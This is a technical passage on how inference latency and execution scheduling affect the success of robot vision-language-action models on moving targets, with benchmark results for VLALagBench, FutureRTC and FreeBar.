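With K = 16, s = 8 and L = 2, the arm can move at most twice as fast. It also has to slow down to grasp something, because the gripper takes the same time to close at any arm speed. At double speed, the hand can be 4 cm ahead of where it should be when the gripper closes.

### What latency does to success

Most simulated tests of robot models use still scenes, where a slow model finishes later but doesn't necessarily fail more often. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, put the targets in motion. They chose four tasks that the models almost always complete when nothing moves:

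- Release: drop a package into a moving basket with an opening 12.2 cm wide.
- Set-down: place a bowl within 3 cm of the centre of a moving plate.
- Grasping: pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet and put it on a still plate.
- Articulated manipulation: pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

The experiments tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 at 20 Hz, with H = 5 and latencies from 0 to 250 ms. Targets moved at constant speeds between 0.001 and 0.2 m/s. Each success rate comes from 200 trials, so the margin of error is at most about 7 percentage points. Pauses did not count towards the limit of 600 actions per trial, so a slow model did not fail merely by running out of time.

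When targets moved at 0.1 m/s and execution was synchronous, 100 ms of latency cut π0.5's success rate at set-down from 71.5% to 40.5%, but its success rate at grasping only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even 200 ms of latency changed success rates by a few percentage points.

Latency makes the robot act on old images and, in synchronous execution, stop repeatedly. During release, 200 ms pauses slowed the arm's average approach by 34%, so it fell behind the basket. The models learned from demonstrations with still objects and don't speed up to compensate.

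### How old the image is

Wen and colleagues measure how outdated the robot's information is by its staleness, the average time between an image and the actions that follow from it. In synchronous execution, the first action starts L steps after the image, the second L + 1 steps after it, and the last L + H − 1. The average is

L + (H − 1)/2.

With H = 5 and L = 2, this average is 2 + 2 = 4 steps, or 200 ms at 20 Hz. A target at 0.1 m/s moves 2 cm in that time, two thirds of the set-down tolerance. By the last action in the chunk, it has moved 3 cm, the entire tolerance. Even without latency, the average would be 100 ms.

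Asynchronous execution doesn't necessarily reduce staleness. In the "lazy" version, the robot requests a chunk just early enough to avoid a pause. If inference takes L steps, the robot skips the chunk's first L actions and uses the next H, which are based on an observation L to L + H − 1 steps old, as in synchronous execution. In the "continuous" version, the model starts a new inference as soon as it finishes the last one, so each chunk is used for only L steps and the average age is (3L − 1)/2 steps.

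| Execution | Staleness for L = 2 | Pause per chunk | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, H = 5 | 200 ms | 100 ms | 2.9 |
| Lazy, H = 5 | 200 ms | none | 4 |
| Continuous, H = 2 | 125 ms | none | 10 |

Continuous execution acts on fresher information than lazy execution when L is below 5. With a latency of one step, its staleness is 50 ms, less than that of a synchronous robot with no latency. In that setting, π0.5's success rate at set-down with a plate moving at 0.125 m/s rose from 51.5% to 70.0%.

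### Predicting success

Wen and colleagues predict success by treating latency as if it made the target faster. If S₀(v) is the success rate at target speed v without latency, the success rate with latency is approximately S₀(λv), where

λ = 1 + a · (staleness − staleness₀)/staleness₀ + b · (paused steps)/H.

Here staleness₀ is the staleness without latency, which is two steps. The researchers fit a and b separately for each model and task. For π0.5, they found:

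| Task | a (old images) | b (pauses) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Articulated manipulation | −0.03 | 1.41 |

For set-down with synchronous execution and 100 ms of latency, λ = 1 + 0.33 · (4 − 2)/2 + 0.32 · 2/5 = 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s without latency.

For continuous execution at 50 ms, the staleness is one step and there are no pauses, so λ = 1 − 0.33/2 = 0.835. A plate moving at 0.125 m/s therefore becomes as easy as one moving at 0.104 m/s. Without latency, the success rate was 71.5% at 0.1 m/s and 51.5% at 0.125 m/s. Linear interpolation between these gives an estimated success rate of 68.0%, compared with a measured rate of 70.0%.

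At latencies left out of the fit, the typical error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. With this many trials, chance alone would cause an error of about 4 points. Some of the fitted values for GR00T N1.7 make no physical sense, including one that implies older images improve set-down.

### A computer on the robot or a remote server

Wen and colleagues used the success model to choose the best way to run π0.5 on four computers, for set-down with a plate at 0.075 m/s:

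| Computer and connection | Latency (ms) | Inferences allowed per second | Best choice | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor on the robot | 72.8 | no limit | continuous, H = 2 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| RTX 4090 over Wi-Fi | 37.8 | 20 | continuous, H = 1 | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| Shared H100 over 5G | 42.9 | 5 | asynchronous, H = 4 | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| H100 in a distant data centre | 217.9 | no limit | lazy, H = 5 | 46.1% | 41.5% |

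All four choices also performed best in the measurements. The exact match for the Thor does not test the model, because the researchers fitted the model to that success curve.

The H100 is by far the fastest processor here, but it did worst when it was far away. The Thor and the shared H100 have the same predicted success because both have a staleness of 125 ms. The Thor's images are older when its chunks arrive, but the shared H100 may send a new chunk only every fourth step.

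A chunk takes effect only at the next control step, so the Thor's 72.8 ms counts as 100 ms. Cutting that to 55 ms would change nothing in this test, but a further cut to 49 ms would halve the effective latency.

Each test adds a fixed delay to every inference, so the results don't show the effect of jitter. Jitter could matter most for the distant data centre. π0.5 has K = 10 in these tests, so with H = 5 the stored actions run out 250 ms after the image is taken. That leaves 32 ms of slack on a long network connection whose delay the researchers assumed to be a constant 200 ms. If a chunk arrives after the stored actions run out, the arm stops.

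The researchers also tested MolmoAct2 on a small real arm. They delayed each chunk until a fixed time after its image, which again removed most of the jitter. With a small bag moving at 0.02 m/s, raising the latency from 267 to 467 ms reduced successful grasps from three out of five to none. When the robot dropped the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s, it succeeded in two of five trials with synchronous execution, four with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution. The results follow the same trend as the simulations, but with only five trials per condition, chance could explain the differences.

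### Where asynchronous execution falls short

Asynchronous execution helps most when pauses are the problem. For release at 0.1 m/s with 200 ms of latency, switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57.0% to 92.0%.

The switch raised GR00T N1.7's success in the release task only from 30.0% to 32.0%. The model's main weakness in this task seems to be unfamiliar positions, which changing the timing can't fix. Even without latency and with an almost still basket, it succeeded in just 52% of release trials, compared with about 97% when objects were in their original places. On the drawer moving at 0.05 m/s, the same switch raised its success from 8.5% to 34.0%.

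A latency of 200 ms was too long for precise tasks under all three ways of running the model. Without latency, π0.5 got the bowl to rest on the plate in 90% of set-down trials, averaged over all target speeds. At 200 ms, this fell to 65% under synchronous execution, 67% under lazy and 70% under continuous. Lazy and continuous execution keep the arm moving while the model computes, but the plate also moves during that time.

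Asynchronous execution can lower the success rate. With 250 ms of latency and an almost still plate, synchronous execution succeeded in 94.5% of set-down trials and lazy execution in 82.5%. The asynchronous robot skips the first five actions of each chunk and uses the next five, which the model probably predicts less accurately because they are further in the future.

*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports a similar limit for a two-speed design like the one for hearing aids. The design succeeded slightly less often when it ran asynchronously than when it waited for each result. Training the fast part on outdated inputs from the slow part then raised the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

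### Forecasting the moment of execution

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, try to give the model up-to-date information by forecasting it. The robot already knows which actions it will carry out before the new chunk arrives, so FutureRTC proceeds as follows:

1. It adds those actions to the arm's current position, and a small network corrects the result, because arms don't follow commands exactly.
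2. A second network predicts what the cameras will see. It works on the model's internal description of the image instead of on pixels, shifts the parts that the robot will move, and fills in what comes into view behind them.
3. The unchanged robot model uses both forecasts to generate a chunk for the moment when it will arrive. The robot therefore starts with the first action and skips none.

This adds 3.64 ms to an inference of 98.8 ms with π0.5. Jiang and colleagues also tested how much each forecast matters by giving the model the true future image, the true future position or both. These are success rates on simulated household tasks with still objects, with the robot always starting at the first action:

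| What the model receives | Delay of 5 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old image, old position | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| Old image, true position | 47.2% | 1.9% |
| True image, old position | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| True image, true position | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Both forecast by FutureRTC | 94.2% | 88.5% |

Almost all the harm to π0.5 comes from the old image, but for SmolVLA, a smaller model, the position matters too. In the same tasks with a delay of 20 steps (one second), real-time chunking reached 73.7% and the version trained on simulated delays reached 74.0%.

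A robot that stops and waits should keep the full 96.6% success rate in these still scenes, but it would be much slower. It needs about 156 steps per task and a new chunk every 25 steps, so six pauses of 20 steps would bring the total to roughly 280. FutureRTC takes 175 steps, over a third fewer, but its success rate is eight percentage points lower.

FutureRTC also had the highest success rates on a real two-armed robot that stacked plates, folded a towel and hung up cups, with 20 trials per task and total latencies of about 170 and 320 ms. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may struggle when people or other machines change the scene, because it mainly predicts changes the robot itself causes. It did well on the 12 simulated throwing and balancing tasks, where objects move, but nobody has published results from testing it on Wen and colleagues' moving plates.

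### What barrier guidance guarantees

FreeBar, a method from Yu and colleagues, also tries to make consecutive chunks fit together, but with less computation. It borrows from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a machine within a safe region. These functions turn the region's boundary into a condition on each command, and the controller changes a command only as much as needed to meet that condition.

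In FreeBar, the condition concerns the difference between the new chunk and the remaining actions of the old one:

E = ½ Σ wᵢ · ‖new actionᵢ − old actionᵢ‖².

The weights wᵢ are 1 for committed actions and fall to zero for later ones, much as in real-time chunking. Let t run from 0 at the start of the refinement to 1 at the end. At each step, FreeBar checks whether E is shrinking fast enough. If it isn't, a short formula gives the smallest correction that makes it do so. In theory, this ensures

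E(t) ≤ E(0) · (1 − t)^α,

where α sets how strictly FreeBar enforces agreement. With α = 1, at most a quarter of the original difference remains when three quarters of the refinement is done, and none remains at the end.

Unlike real-time chunking, FreeBar doesn't have to trace its corrections back through the model. On an RTX 4090, π0.5 took 93 ms with FreeBar and 150 ms with real-time chunking. With six actions per chunk, a real robot sorting objects from a conveyor belt succeeded in 93% of 30 trials with FreeBar, 77% with real-time chunking and 63% with plain asynchronous execution. With twelve actions per chunk, the success rates were 83% with FreeBar and 80% with real-time chunking.

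The barrier limits only how far one chunk departs from the previous one. Despite its name, it does not keep the arm away from people or obstacles. If the old chunk is moving the arm toward a collision, the constraint holds the new chunk to the same path for the committed actions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the robot less responsive in fast-changing scenes.

Even the agreement between chunks is not strictly guaranteed. The limit on E assumes infinitely small refinement steps, but the real model takes four to ten, and the researchers cap the size of the correction to keep it stable. They describe the result as a property of the idealised method, not a formal guarantee of the kind that control barrier functions normally provide.
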